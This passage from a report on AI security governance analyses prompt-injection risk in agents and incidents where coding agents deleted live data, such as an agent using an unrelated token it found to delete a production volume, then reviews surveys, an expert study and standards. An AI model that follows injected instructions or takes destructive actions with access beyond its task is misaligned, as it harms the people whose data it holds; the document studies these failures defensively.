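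Testing has to be continuous because attackers keep finding new methods. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), by the AI developer Reflection, lists six rounds of Gray Swan's public contest between late 2025 and August 2026, with scenarios that include data theft and data destruction. It also describes a new contest that targets agents in the software that customers use, which should give more realistic results than tests of the model alone. Even a perfect score would leave some doubt. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions about its alignment tests that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

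### Why the damage depends on permissions

An organisation that can't rule out a successful injection can still limit what an attacker could do with one. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Willison, 2025) uses "lethal trifecta" for a system that can read private data, reads untrusted text and can send data out. Copilot had all three. Removing any one of them blocks this kind of theft, though each removal has a drawback. Here is what each removal would mean for the shop's complaints agent.

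| What the agent lacks | What hidden text in an email could still do | What the shop gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Private data | Send out information that was public anyway | The agent can't look up orders |
| Untrusted content | Nothing, because no outsider can put text in front of the agent | The agent can't read customers' emails |
| A way to send data out | Spoil a draft reply | An employee has to send every reply |

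The shop would probably choose the last option, since an agent that can't read complaints can't answer them. It would still have to look carefully for ways data could get out. Copilot couldn't send email on its own, but loading an image was enough to leak data. Opening a web page or editing a document that outsiders can read would also let data out.

Reddy and Gujral suggest another approach, which is to keep outside text away from internal documents, or at least to label it so that the model treats it as information only. Labels are easy to add, but they work only if the model treats the text as labeled. A firmer separation would use two agents. The first reads the emails, has no other tools, and fills in a form with an order number and a complaint type chosen from a fixed list. The second can open the order database but sees only the form. This keeps the stranger's sentences from reaching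 the second agent, but it also leaves out any details that don't fit the form.

The three-part rule covers only theft. An agent that can't send data out could still delete orders if it has a tool for deleting them. The shop should therefore also ask what the worst thing is that the agent could do if an attacker wrote its instructions. The question is useful even without an attacker, because an agent can do the same thing by mistake.

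### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes booking software for car rental firms. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, founder Jer Crane describes how a coding agent deleted the company's live database on April 24, 2026. The agent was Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6.

Crane had the agent working in the staging environment, a copy of the system used for tests. The agent ran into a mismatch in login details and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of storage, at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. It needed a token to do this, searched for one, and found it in an unrelated file, where Crane had stored it for adding and removing web domains. The token also allowed deletions, and the volume held the live data. Railway's system deleted the volume on a single request without requiring confirmation, and the whole thing took nine seconds.

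The volume's backups disappeared with it, and the latest copy that Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday, rental firms had no record of the customers who arrived to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

Crane published this account while the data still seemed lost, so retellings based on it alone overstate the damage. Leib (2026) reported on April 30, in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, that Crane and Railway both said the data had been restored. Some retellings contain other errors. For example, Mallett (2026) says in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* that Anthropic operates Cursor, but Anthropic supplied only the model.

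*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Abdelwahab, gives Railway's account, which differs from Crane's on two points. Crane wrote that Railway stored backups in the same volume as the data, so deleting the volume deleted both. Abdelwahab says Railway also kept disaster backups at another site, and that the deletion made the backups look unavailable. Crane also wrote that every Railway token had full power. According to Abdelwahab, narrower tokens existed, but Crane's token covered the entire account, and Railway's process for creating tokens had not made the difference obvious.

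Crane and Abdelwahab may both be partly right about the tokens. Abdelwahab's description suggests that a user could limit an ordinary token to one workspace, project or environment, but not to one kind of action. A token restricted to staging could not have accessed the live database, but a token for managing the live site's domains might still have been able to delete the site's data, which is Crane's main complaint.

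Crane asked the agent to explain itself, and it listed the safety rules it had broken. This "confession", which featured prominently in news reports, is poor evidence of why the deletion happened, because a model generates such an explanation afterwards, in the same way as any other text. The list does show that the rules were in the prompt and did not prevent the deletion. Crane's conclusion that system prompts are "advisory, not enforcing" seems right.

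On the three-part test, the loss was a governance failure by Railway. Railway controlled the system that accepted the request. It had already warned in its documentation that this request deleted a volume permanently, whereas a deletion through its website took effect only after 48 hours. Eleven days before the PocketOS incident, another customer had lost live data through the same request. Replying to that customer's post, *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026), a Railway employee confirmed that the request bypassed the 48-hour delay. The missing control can't have been hard to add, because Railway extended the delay to these requests within days of the PocketOS deletion.

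PocketOS shares the blame. Crane has a fair excuse for the token, since Railway concedes that its process was unclear, but a weaker one for the backups. Railway's documentation stated that wiping a volume deleted its backups, and a company whose customers depend on its records every morning should keep a recent copy elsewhere.

### The 48,000 files

In September 2026, a developer posted on Reddit that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. The post has since disappeared, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. Antipov (2026) gives the fullest summary of the post in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* and notes that nobody has independently confirmed the size of the loss.

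The developer was repairing software that analysed historical stock options. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), the agent had instructions to fix and test copies of the files and leave the live ones alone. Ten of the eleven jobs went well. The last was to rebuild the mirror, a test copy of the project.

The agent found that the existing script couldn't refresh the mirror, so it wrote a new one to delete the old mirror first. The mirror contained 614 junctions, which look like ordinary Windows folders but point to another place on the disk. The script followed them into the live project and deleted what it found there. Of the 55,550 deletions recorded in its log, 7,332 were in the old mirror and 48,218 were in the live project.

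The developer used Git, a program that stores earlier versions of files, but the script had damaged those versions too. Git could still list thousands of file names but could not restore their contents. The developer had no current copy on another machine. The agent reported the mistake in a message telling the developer to stop and read, but by then the script had finished.

Even someone who reacted quickly would have lost thousands of files before stopping the script by hand. Rounding the loss to 48,000 files gives:

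48,000 ÷ 103 ≈ 466 files a second

466 × 10 = 4,660 files

The script would therefore delete about 4,660 files before a person who reacts in ten seconds could stop it. Ten seconds is also optimistic, because the developer expected the script to delete thousands of files and a screen full of deletions would not have looked wrong. An automatic limit that paused the script after 100 deletions would have acted in about a fifth of a second.

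"Governance failure" is a little grand for this if the developer was working alone. But the test is easy to apply to the backup, because the developer knew how Git worked and could easily have kept a copy elsewhere. It is harder to apply to isolation. Claude Code has a sandbox, a mode that restricts which files its commands can reach, but Antipov notes that the built-in version doesn't work on Windows without WSL2, an added Linux layer. Anthropic decides which systems the sandbox supports, and many Windows users probably don't know they are working without it.

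### Controls on agents

The table estimates what each of the usual controls would have done in the three cases.

| Control | EchoLeak | PocketOS | 48,000 files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate identity for the agent | Little, as Copilot needs the employee's files | Could have kept the agent from opening Crane's token file | Could have denied it write access to the live project |
| Short-lived credentials | Nothing | The stray token would probably have expired | Nothing, as the script used no token |
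| Least privilege | Less data within reach | A token without deletion rights would have prevented the loss | Read-only access to live files would have prevented the loss |
| Isolated test environment | Nothing | Would have worked if no live token was within reach | Would have worked if no junction led out of it |
| Approval of irreversible actions | Nothing, as the leak looked like a normal answer | Would probably have prevented the loss | Only if the request showed the live files |
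| Logs | Could have shown afterwards what leaked | Could have explained the deletion | Counted the lost files |
| Stop mechanism | Too late after a single answer | Too late after a single request | Could have limited the loss if it acted within seconds |
| Backups out of reach | Nothing, as nobody can recall leaked data | Quick recovery | Quick recovery |

An agent often runs under the account of the person who started it, so it has all of that person's access, and the logs record its actions as that person's. Railway's system treated the agent's request exactly like one from a programmer. If the agent has its own account, the owner can give it fewer permissions and shut it off without locking out an employee. A service can also apply stricter rules to agents. Prisma, which makes database software, says its tool now blocks the most destructive commands from agents it detects until a person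 consents. Services could detect agents more reliably if agents always had their own accounts.

Short-lived credentials expire after a set time, perhaps an hour, so a copy left in a file soon becomes useless. Crane's token was long-lived, but Railway's newer connection for agents issues short-lived tokens, keeps none on the user's disk and lets the user pick which projects the agent can reach. These improvements also reduce the danger from stolen credentials, such as the OAuth grant that let an attacker into Vercel. The connection's fixed set of tools limits which actions are available, but an agent can still use a permitted tool on the wrong project, so Abdelwahab goes too far in saying that the fixed set makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue.

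Least privilege means giving an agent only the permissions its task requires. The owner should restrict both what the agent can access and what it can do there. The shop's complaints agent, for instance, might be allowed to read this month's orders but not change them, and to draft refunds but not pay them. Owners tend to grant too many permissions because a missing one interrupts the work immediately, while an unnecessary one may cause no trouble for a year.

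In both deletions, the test environment failed because it contained a way to reach outside it, through a token in one case and a set of junctions in the other. Before running an agent in a test environment, the owner should therefore search the environment for live credentials and links to live files. This is easier with a container or a separate machine, since it starts out empty and the owner chooses what to put in.

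Logs don't prevent incidents, but operators need them to work out what to restore and whom to warn. They should record each tool call and its result, along with the text the model had just read, because an injected instruction may be visible only in that text. The agent must not have write access to the logs or the stop mechanism. Stopping an agent properly means ending its running programs and cancelling its credentials, since a script it has already launched can keep running without it.

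Backups are the most dependable protection against deletion because they work whatever caused it. The agent must have no credentials that can alter them, and somebody must occasionally test restoring them. If the shop copies its orders every hour to an account that no agent can open, a deletion can make it lose at most an hour of orders, plus the time needed to restore the rest.

Delayed deletion is nearly as good and often simpler. Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes of the deletion, so a 48-hour delay would have been ample. Neither method helps once an agent has sent data to a stranger. For actions like that, an organisation has to rely on permissions or a person's prior approval.

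### Approval fatigue

Human approval is less safe than it sounds, because a person who gets many requests, nearly all of them harmless, tends to start approving them without reading. This approval fatigue is similar to the alert fatigue that security analysts experience. None of the incidents above is reported to have involved it, so the argument rests on how people respond to other warnings.

Prisma's own history shows that a warning may offer little protection. When a database no longer matched its recorded structure, the company's tool used to offer to reset it, warn that all data would be lost, and let the user agree by typing one letter. Prisma has since removed the offer and now argues that a tool should make the catastrophic action impossible to start.

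Requesting approval less often can be safer. Suppose a shop's agent asks for approval 100 times a day. Reading each request properly takes 30 seconds, or 50 minutes in all, so a busy employee spends three seconds on each and finishes in five minutes. If only four of the 100 actions are irreversible and the shop requires approval for those alone, the employee can spend two minutes on each. Each irreversible action then gets 40 times as much attention as before, and the employee spends only three more minutes a day on approvals.

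It is hard to know which four they are. In the PocketOS case, the agent said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. The September developer would probably have approved a request to delete an old mirror, because that was the job. An approval request should therefore show what the action will affect, and ordinary software should work this out from a trial run, because the model's summary would repeat the model's mistake. A developer who expected about 7,300 deletions and saw 55,550 would have had a good reason to refuse.

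The agent must also be unable to give the approval itself. Crane proposes confirming by text message or email, or by typing the name of the volume. Typing the name is a weak check because an agent can do it as easily as a person can. A text message is better, as long as the agent can't read the phone's messages.

### Model errors or governance failures?

One could object that governance had little to do with these losses. Crane had paid for one of the most capable models at the time and had written explicit safety rules. The September developer had said to leave the live files alone. Both gave sensible instructions, but the agents did something a careful engineer wouldn't have done. On this view, the model was defective, the company that built it should improve it, and blaming governance shifts responsibility to the customer.

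The models made serious errors, as the objection says, and their developers are responsible for reducing them. But a missing control can also be a cause of the same loss. In a post about the earlier deletion at Railway, antjanlaban described choosing the wrong volume while trying to fix a different problem. If that was a person's mistake, as the post suggests, replacing the agent with a person would not have made Railway's request safe.

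Such errors were also foreseeable. Claude Code deleted another developer's live database and its snapshots, which Ferreira, writing for Tom's Hardware, blamed on wide-ranging permissions. Windows Central's *This is a critical failure on my part* reports that Google's Antigravity agent wiped a user's entire D: drive. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a user of OpenAI's coding agent describes losing 700 gigabytes after asking it to delete unnecessary files in one project. Docker, which sells tools for isolating software, describes an agent that deleted 15 years of family photos. The owner recovered them only because Apple's iCloud keeps deleted files for 30 days.

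These are anecdotes, several of them from unverified posts, and nobody has counted the agent sessions that ended well, so we can't use them to estimate how often agents delete the wrong thing. They do show that it happens with products from several developers, which is enough to warn an organisation of the risk.

Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, gives a third answer: these are failures of tools, not agents. Madden writes for Prisma, which sells a database tool designed to prevent such failures, but the argument fits the PocketOS case well. It is also compatible with blaming governance, because someone at Railway decided how its deletion request would work, and someone at PocketOS decided what the agent could reach.

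Better models would help. A more careful one would recognise a junction, read the documentation before deleting a volume, or ask first. But progress is uneven. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup* describes how a newer model than the one at PocketOS mistook a user's home directory for a temporary copy. In the 2026 competition, resistance to injection depended more on a model's family and training than on its general ability, so a buyer can't assume that a more capable model is safer.

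Firms also give better models more work, so destructive errors can become more frequent even as the error rate per task falls. Suppose an agent makes one destructive error in every 10,000 tasks. A firm that gives it 500 tasks a day can expect an error every 20 days. If a new model is ten times as reliable and the firm gives it 10,000 tasks a day, the firm can expect an error every ten days. More capable agents may also be better at finding a forgotten token and working out what it can do. Improving the model does not move backups to a separate account or reduce a token's excessive permissions.

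Some losses are only model errors. Suppose the shop gives its agent a separate account, lets it change only draft replies, and backs up the drafts every hour. The agent then deletes all the drafts, and staff lose 40 minutes of work. The shop could have prevented this by having someone approve every change to a draft, but that would take far more than 40 minutes, so the loss is not a governance failure.

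## How often governance fails, according to surveys and experts

Individual incidents show how a missing control leads to a loss, but not how often controls are missing. The annual *Cost of a Data Breach* study is one attempt to measure this. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, interviews people at organisations that recently had a breach, and IBM funds the study, analyses the answers and publishes them. The 2026 edition covers 602 organisations with breaches between March 2025 and February 2026, according to IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026). The 2025 edition, the first with questions about AI governance, covered 600.

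| Finding | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Had a security incident involving an AI model or application | 13% | 21% |
| Had a security incident involving shadow AI | 20% | 43% |
| Had a finished AI governance policy | 37% | 32% |
| Were still writing a policy | 22% | 33% |
| Had no policy | 41% | 35% |
| Had strict approval processes for AI deployments (in 2025, only among organisations with a policy) | 45% | 38% |
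| Lacked proper AI access controls (only among organisations with an AI incident) | 97% | 92% |

The 2025 figures all come from IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025). For 2026, IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) gives the 92% figure and reports AI incidents at roughly one in five organisations. The other 2026 figures come from ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control* (2026), an analysis of IBM's full 2026 report. Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives the same 21% and 43% figures.

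The rise in incidents is too large to be due to chance differences in who took part. In 2025, 11% of organisations were unsure whether they had had a shadow AI incident. Even if all of them had, that year's total would have been 31%, well below the later figure of 43%. Organisations may also have become better at recognising these incidents, so the actual number may not have doubled. UpGuard's figure of eight in ten employees can't be compared with IBM's because it measures use of unapproved tools, not incidents.

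The fall in finished policies, from roughly 222 organisations to 193, is less certain. If both samples had been random, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in fifteen. The share with no policy also fell, so more organisations in the 2026 group were partway through writing one. The results therefore don't show a simple decline, although an unfinished policy offers no protection.

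The approval figures are the easiest to misread. In 2025 the 45% referred only to organisations that had a policy, so strict approval processes existed in about 17% of the whole sample:

0.37 × 0.45 ≈ 0.17

The share fell to about 12% if the 2026 figure has the same base, but strict approval became more than twice as common if the figure covers the whole sample. ComplexDiscovery compares the 38% directly with the 45%, which is valid only if both have the same base, but it discusses the 2026 figures on controls as if they covered all the breached organisations. The same doubt applies to the reported falls in staff training on AI risks (from 36% to 30%) and in audits for unapproved AI (from 34% to 29%).

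Sources also disagree about which organisations the 2026 figure of 68% without a finished policy covers. Baker Donelson applies it to organisations that had an AI incident, while ComplexDiscovery applies it to all breached organisations. ComplexDiscovery is probably right, because the corresponding 2025 figure covered all breached organisations.

### Causes and costs of AI incidents

Compromised APIs, applications or plug-ins tied with cloud misconfigurations as the leading cause of AI incidents in 2026, at 27% each. They also led in 2025, at 30%, ahead of model inversion (24%), evasion (21%), prompt injection (17%) and data poisoning (15%). IBM concludes that many of these breaches came from weaknesses in an organisation's wider systems rather than flaws in a particular model. That fits the Vercel case, where an attacker got in through a connected app, and the DeepSeek case, where a researcher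 got in through an open database.

The costs complicate this conclusion. ComplexDiscovery lists the average cost of a breach by the type of AI incident involved.

| Type of incident | Average cost of the breach, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Model inversion | $6.07 million |
| Prompt injection | $5.89 million |
| Cloud misconfiguration affecting AI | $5.25 million |
| Malicious model | $4.94 million |
| Model evasion | $4.72 million |
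| Compromised app, API or plug-in | $4.37 million |
| All breaches in the study, with or without AI | $4.99 million |

The two most expensive types of incident were attacks on the model itself. Compromised apps were one of the two most common causes but the least expensive on the list. An organisation would therefore secure its plug-ins first if it considered only frequency, but the model first if it considered only cost.

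Neither ranking deserves much confidence. About 126 organisations in the 2026 study had an AI incident, and 27% of them is only about 34. The rarer types must have even fewer cases, so one very expensive breach could change an average a lot. The averages also include all the costs of a breach, such as lost customers and legal fees, and a breach that involved prompt injection may have involved other failures too.

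### What a study of breached organisations can show

Every organisation in the study had suffered a breach. With no unbreached organisations for comparison, the study can't support IBM's statement that "Ungoverned systems are more likely to be breached" (IBM's *13% Of Organizations Reported Breaches Of AI Models Or Applications* (2025)). It can show only whether organisations whose breach involved AI differed from those whose breach did not.

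Ponemon also acknowledges that its researchers picked the organisations by judgement, so margins of error don't apply. They didn't test whether the organisations that declined to take part were different. They believe the sample leans towards organisations with mature security programmes, so the real shortage of policies might be worse than the reported one. But interviewees are describing their own employer's failings, and nobody knows whether they are too harsh or too kind. Each year's sample is new, so a change between two years doesn't mean that any one organisation improved or got worse.

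The study also leaves out very small and very large breaches. In 2025 it covered only those with 2,960 to 113,620 compromised records. The McHire flaw, which by the researchers' count exposed more than 64 million job applicants, would have been hundreds of times too big to include.

Small differences in survey wording seem to change the results a great deal. The 2025 report states that 63% of organisations lacked an AI governance policy, but also that 87% had no governance policies or processes to mitigate AI risk. Both figures can be true only if the second question was narrower.

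IBM sells security and data-protection products, and its article presenting the 2026 findings to executives also advertises them. This doesn't make the numbers false, but it probably affects which ones become headlines, since a figure like "97% lacked access controls" helps sell access controls.

IBM's 2025 report also examined 30 factors, one at a time, for their association with the cost of a breach. AI governance policies were associated with a cost about $147,000 lower, or 3% of that year's average of $4.44 million. Board oversight was associated with a reduction of about $111,000, the smallest among the factors linked to lower costs. These are only associations, and a policy might do more to prevent breaches than to reduce their cost. Still, nothing in these figures suggests that a written policy makes a large difference to the cost once a breach has happened.

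The same report divides the root causes of all breaches, most of which had nothing to do with AI, into malicious or criminal attacks (51%), human error (26%) and IT failure (23%). Attackers' skill can't explain the 49% caused by error or IT failure, which supports the general claim about governance but doesn't help explain the attacks. The support is limited, because some errors and IT failures also happen in well-run organisations, as with the employee who photographed the screen.

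### How much the 92% means

In the 2026 study, 92% of organisations with an AI incident lacked proper access controls on their AI. That figure means little on its own, because such controls may be rare everywhere. IBM also reports that only 40% of all the organisations in the study used access controls on AI models and data, so 60% did not. We can use these figures to work out how common missing controls were among organisations that reported no AI incident.

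Organisations that had an AI incident and lacked controls make up 92% of 21%, or about 19% of the sample. Subtracting them from the 60% leaves about 41% of the sample, which must come from the 79% that reported no AI incident:

(0.60 − 0.92 × 0.21) / 0.79 ≈ 0.51

In approximate numbers of organisations:

| | AI incident | No AI incident reported | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lacked access controls | 116 | 245 | 361 |
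| Had access controls | 10 | 231 | 241 |
| Total | 126 | 476 | 602 |
| Share lacking controls | 92% | 51% | 60% |

The 92% figure alone can make the difference look larger than it is, because 51% of the organisations that had no AI incident also lacked the controls. The gap is still large. About 32% of organisations without the controls had an incident, compared with about 4% of those with them, a ratio of roughly eight to one.

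That ratio is only valid if "access controls" was defined the same way in both questions, and it may not have been. The 92% lacked *proper* controls, which ComplexDiscovery explains as role-based access and multifactor authentication on the models themselves. The 40% reported using access controls of any kind on AI models and data. An organisation with one shared password could perhaps be counted as having access controls in the second group while still lacking proper ones. If fewer than 40% of the whole sample had proper controls, the gap shrinks quickly.

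| Share of the whole sample with proper controls | Share lacking them among organisations without an AI incident |
|---|---|
| 40% | 51% |
| 20% | 77% |
| 10% | 89% |
| 8% | 92% |

If the true figure were 8%, there would be no gap. That is an extreme assumption, but 20% is plausible and would cut the gap from 41 percentage points to 15.

Several other things could distort the comparison. An organisation that has just had an AI incident will look hard at its controls and may judge them improper because they failed. An organisation that hardly uses AI may report neither controls nor incidents, which would make the gap look smaller than it is. Missing controls can also hide incidents, such as an intruder using a shared account, so some of the 245 organisations without controls may have had an AI incident that they never found.

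Even a real gap wouldn't prove that access controls would have stopped these attacks, because how useful those controls are depends on the type of attack, and the 92% figure doesn't separate the types. Multifactor authentication on the furniture shop's model would help against a thief with an engineer's stolen password, but not against a customer who types a prompt injection into the public chat window, because the shop wants customers to have that access. The control that matters for a prompt injection like this is the limit on what the assistant can reach.

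Among organisations that had an AI incident, the share without proper controls fell from 97% in 2025 to 92% in 2026. In 2025, two or three of about 78 such organisations had proper controls, and in 2026 about ten of 126 did. A difference of seven or eight organisations is too small to establish a trend.

### Comparison with other evidence

In the University of Melbourne and KPMG survey of workers, about two in five employees said their organisation had a policy or guidance on generative AI. In IBM's 2025 study, which covers a similar period, 37% of breached organisations had a finished AI policy. The worker survey offers a rough comparison group because it didn't select employers that had suffered a breach.

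In both sources, most organisations had no policy in force. The sources also suggest that breached organisations were about as likely to have one as other organisations, which counts against the idea that a missing policy explains a breach. The comparison is crude because employees may not know about a policy that their security chief wrote, "guidance" is a looser word than "policy", and the mix of countries and industries differs. It is still a better test of that idea than IBM's figure alone.

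Evidence on access controls is more consistent. The VPN company's scan found a basic login check on only 2% of exposed AI endpoints. Its main advantage over a survey is that it didn't depend on people's accounts of their own employers. But it looked for exposed systems, so it naturally found few that were well protected. The scan confirms that missing access controls are a common fault, but it doesn't confirm any of IBM's percentages.

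The sources disagree sharply on how often organisations detect incidents themselves. Organisations' own monitoring revealed only 5% of the AI Incident Database cases that Mumtaz and colleagues coded. In IBM's 2025 study, organisations' own security teams and tools identified 50% of breaches and 57% of breaches involving shadow AI.

Most of that difference probably comes from how each collection finds its cases. Public databases rely heavily on published reports, and journalists tend to hear about a failure when an outsider has noticed it. If a company discovers a leak itself and isn't obliged to announce it, the case may never appear. Ponemon's interviewees can describe only breaches their organisation knows about, which favours those its own staff caught. The databases therefore make it look as if organisations catch almost none of their own failures, while Ponemon's interviews overstate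 how many they catch.

Neither kind of data has a good denominator. Incident counts don't show how many AI systems ran all year without an incident, and a rise in incidents may only reflect more use of AI or more press coverage of it.

A better study would record organisations' controls before anyone knew which would suffer a breach. Cyber insurers are well placed to run one, since they can question applicants about their controls and later see who makes a claim. They would need to ask every applicant the same precise questions about AI and publish the results for both those who claimed and those who didn't.

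### What 272 experts expected

Surveys of past breaches provide little information about rare and very large losses, so researchers also ask experts for their judgement. Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their own. Anonymity is meant to stop them from deferring to the most senior person. The study recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. The panel included university researchers, risk managers from banks and other large companies, and staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes, according to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*.

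The experts judged 24 risks, rating severity only in areas they said they knew. For each risk they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The researchers then turned the points into a weighted average. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* gives the example of an expert who assigns 20%, 30%, 30%, 15% and 5% to the five levels:

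0.20 × 1 + 0.30 × 2 + 0.30 × 3 + 0.15 × 4 + 0.05 × 5 = 2.55

One of the 24 risks was "governance failure", which the MIT repository uses to mean inadequate regulation rather than a company's own lapses. The risk called "AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks" is closer to the losses in IBM's study.

The panel put the chance of a catastrophic outcome from governance failure at about 14% if companies and governments carried on as they were. Neither governance failure nor security vulnerabilities ranked among the five most severe risks, the lowest of which averaged 3.44 out of 5. If companies and governments instead made pragmatic, affordable efforts to reduce the risks, the experts put the chance of catastrophe from each of the two at between 5% and 10%.

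Good governance roughly means affordable effort, so the difference between the scenarios shows how much the panel expected such governance to achieve. Average severity fell for every risk, but only by 0.36 to 0.53 points on the five-point scale. One expert on security vulnerabilities expected measures such as signed software, isolation and practised incident response to make the worst outcomes rarer, but thought "substantial" incidents, a level that includes losses of $1 million to $100 million, would stay common because more organisations would be using AI. The average cost of a breach in IBM's study falls within that range.

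These probabilities are opinions, and probably on the high side. The panelists work on AI risk, and many of them volunteered. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give higher odds of disaster than forecasters with good track records do. The instructions also did not define "pragmatic" efforts, so experts could have imagined quite different measures.

### Who the panel held responsible

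For most risks, the experts assigned the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to what the study calls governance actors (governments, regulators and standards bodies). They rated users and the public as the most vulnerable but only minimally to moderately responsible. Businesses that put AI into their own products or operations, like the furniture shop, came in between.

Some experts thought that this assigned too little responsibility to those businesses. On security, one wrote that "The model is not where the vulnerability is" and said it lies in the wider system, which the business deploying the AI configures. On privacy, another drew on experience at such a business to argue that the deploying business should bear the main responsibility, because it decides what data to send, how long to keep the logs and who has access. Most of the incidents described earlier support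 these two experts. DeepSeek's open database and the unlocked endpoints at McKinsey were faults in the system around a model, and a better model would not have fixed them. EchoLeak is a partial exception, because the attack depended on the model following instructions in a stranger's email.

Saeri and colleagues warn that when many parties share responsibility, none of them may take it. The lack of governance around the caseworker's chatbot is a small example of this problem.

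### A harm or a cause of harms?

The experts also interpreted governance failure differently when they rated it. One gave it a 40% chance of catastrophe and called it a direct cause of other harms, especially reckless competition between developers and unsafe deployment. This expert's example was secret work on autonomous weapons, which could later threaten people far from the intended battlefield.

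Another expert argued that regulators cannot be victims of governance failure because they are responsible for it. When governance fails, this expert said, regulators have done their jobs badly, but other people suffer the harm. A third expert replied, in effect, that even AI developers can be victims, since weak rules expose each company's staff to the recklessness of rival companies.

If, as the first expert argues, governance failure does its damage through weapons, cyberattacks and unsafe systems, then the deaths in the weapons example also belong under weapons, and the study has counted the same catastrophe twice. In that case, the 14% can't be added to the figures for other risks, and it doesn't make sense to rank governance failure against the harms it leads to. The researchers didn't estimate the chance that at least one of the catastrophes would happen, and they caution that such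 outcomes are probably correlated.

IBM's study largely avoids this problem because it records the type of attack and the missing controls separately, so one breach can appear under both. The Delphi study had to give governance its own row beside the attacks. Its 14% therefore can't show what share of security losses better governance would have prevented, even if governance means only the public rules the experts had in mind.

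## Standards and laws that require security controls

A public rule prevents a loss only if it leads someone to operate a working control. Suppose a standard requires organisations to monitor their AI systems, and a furniture shop uses an AI assistant. The standard's text has to be clear enough for the shop to know what to do. The shop then has to assign the duty to someone, perhaps the customer service manager, who has to read the assistant's logs every week and keep evidence, such as a dated note of what they showed. Someone outside the shop has to check that evidence, and the shop has to pay a penalty if the manager has stopped reading the logs. The rule can fail at any of these six steps: text, duty, implementation, evidence, outside check and penalty.

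The effect of an outside check depends heavily on what the inspector checks. In an invented example, 60 out of 100 shops have a written rule to read their logs and follow it, 30 have the rule but don't follow it, and ten have no rule and don't read their logs. An inspector who asks to see the rule passes 90 shops. The other ten write a rule and pass the following year, but still only 60 shops read their logs. An inspector who picks a week at random and asks what the manager found in that week's logs would fail 40 shops, and some of those would probably start reading them.

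### Voluntary standards

No law obliges the furniture shop to follow any of the main standards, though a customer or regulator may insist on one.

| Standard | Stage it covers best | Where the chain stops |
|---|---|---|
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) | Deployment | Evidence, which the organisation keeps for itself |
| NIST Cybersecurity Framework (CSF) 2.0 | Runtime | Evidence, which the organisation keeps for itself |
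| ISO/IEC 27001 | Runtime | Outside check, if the organisation pays for an audit |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Training | Outside check, if the organisation pays for an audit |
| ETSI's baseline requirements | Training | Evidence, with a method for outside checks in a separate document |

The AI RMF is most useful at deployment because organisations use its Map function to consider a system's purpose and setting before deciding whether to go ahead. Version 1.0 dates from 2023. In December 2026, NIST released a draft successor, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0 (NIST, 2026). "SI" stands for "super intelligence", which President Trump ordered federal agencies in September to use in place of "AI", according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026). The new name therefore doesn't mean the framework covers only superhuman systems.

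CSF 2.0 is a general cybersecurity guide. Three of its six functions (detect, respond and recover) deal with attacks on running systems, but it wasn't written for AI. NIST's Cyber AI Profile is meant to fill that gap by setting priorities for AI under each function. The preliminary draft, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), was open for comment until January 30, 2026. NIST held three more working sessions in April and May. In mid-November the project page, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, still gave the status as "Reviewing Comments", so organisations had only the year-old draft to work from. NIST is also writing more detailed control overlays, which should be closer to instructions an engineer can follow.

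Companies can be penalized indirectly for not following a voluntary standard. KPMG (2026) expects that regulators may use the profile as a benchmark for whether a company took enough care. KPMG sells compliance advice, but its prediction is reasonable because a regulator or court deciding what a careful firm would have done will look for a published list of controls.

An organisation can hire a certification body to audit it against ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO/IEC 42001. ISO/IEC 27001 covers information security, including access, logging and suppliers. Its controls would have caught DeepSeek's open database, but they don't deal specifically with poisoned training data. ISO/IEC 42001 covers the management of AI and has controls for the origin, quality and preparation of data. The organisation chooses which parts of its business each certificate covers, so a buyer also has to read the scope.

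### What ETSI requires and what it only recommends

ETSI gives the most specific security duties of the five. It sets out 13 principles and names the roles mainly responsible for most of them. Developers create or adapt a model, system operators run it, and data custodians control the data. One organisation can hold several roles. The furniture shop holds all three, because it adapted the model, runs the assistant and controls the archive of chats. It must therefore assign every duty, even though it only rents the model.

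Five of ETSI's principles concern development, and only one, about what to tell users, concerns deployment. The rules on testing and permissions, which matter most at deployment, appear under earlier phases. Developers who train on public data must document where they got it, because ETSI expects them to discover any poisoned data only after training, if at all.

The standard uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, and several controls that would have helped in earlier cases are only recommendations.

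| Required | Only recommended |
|---|---|
| Log what the system and its users do | Analyse the logs |
| Test the system before deployment | Use independent testers |
| Have a recovery plan, and test it | Make sure that a known good state can be restored |
| Keep an audit trail for models, data and prompts | Log each change to the system prompt |
| Give the system only the permissions it needs | Check that an outside supplier follows the standard |

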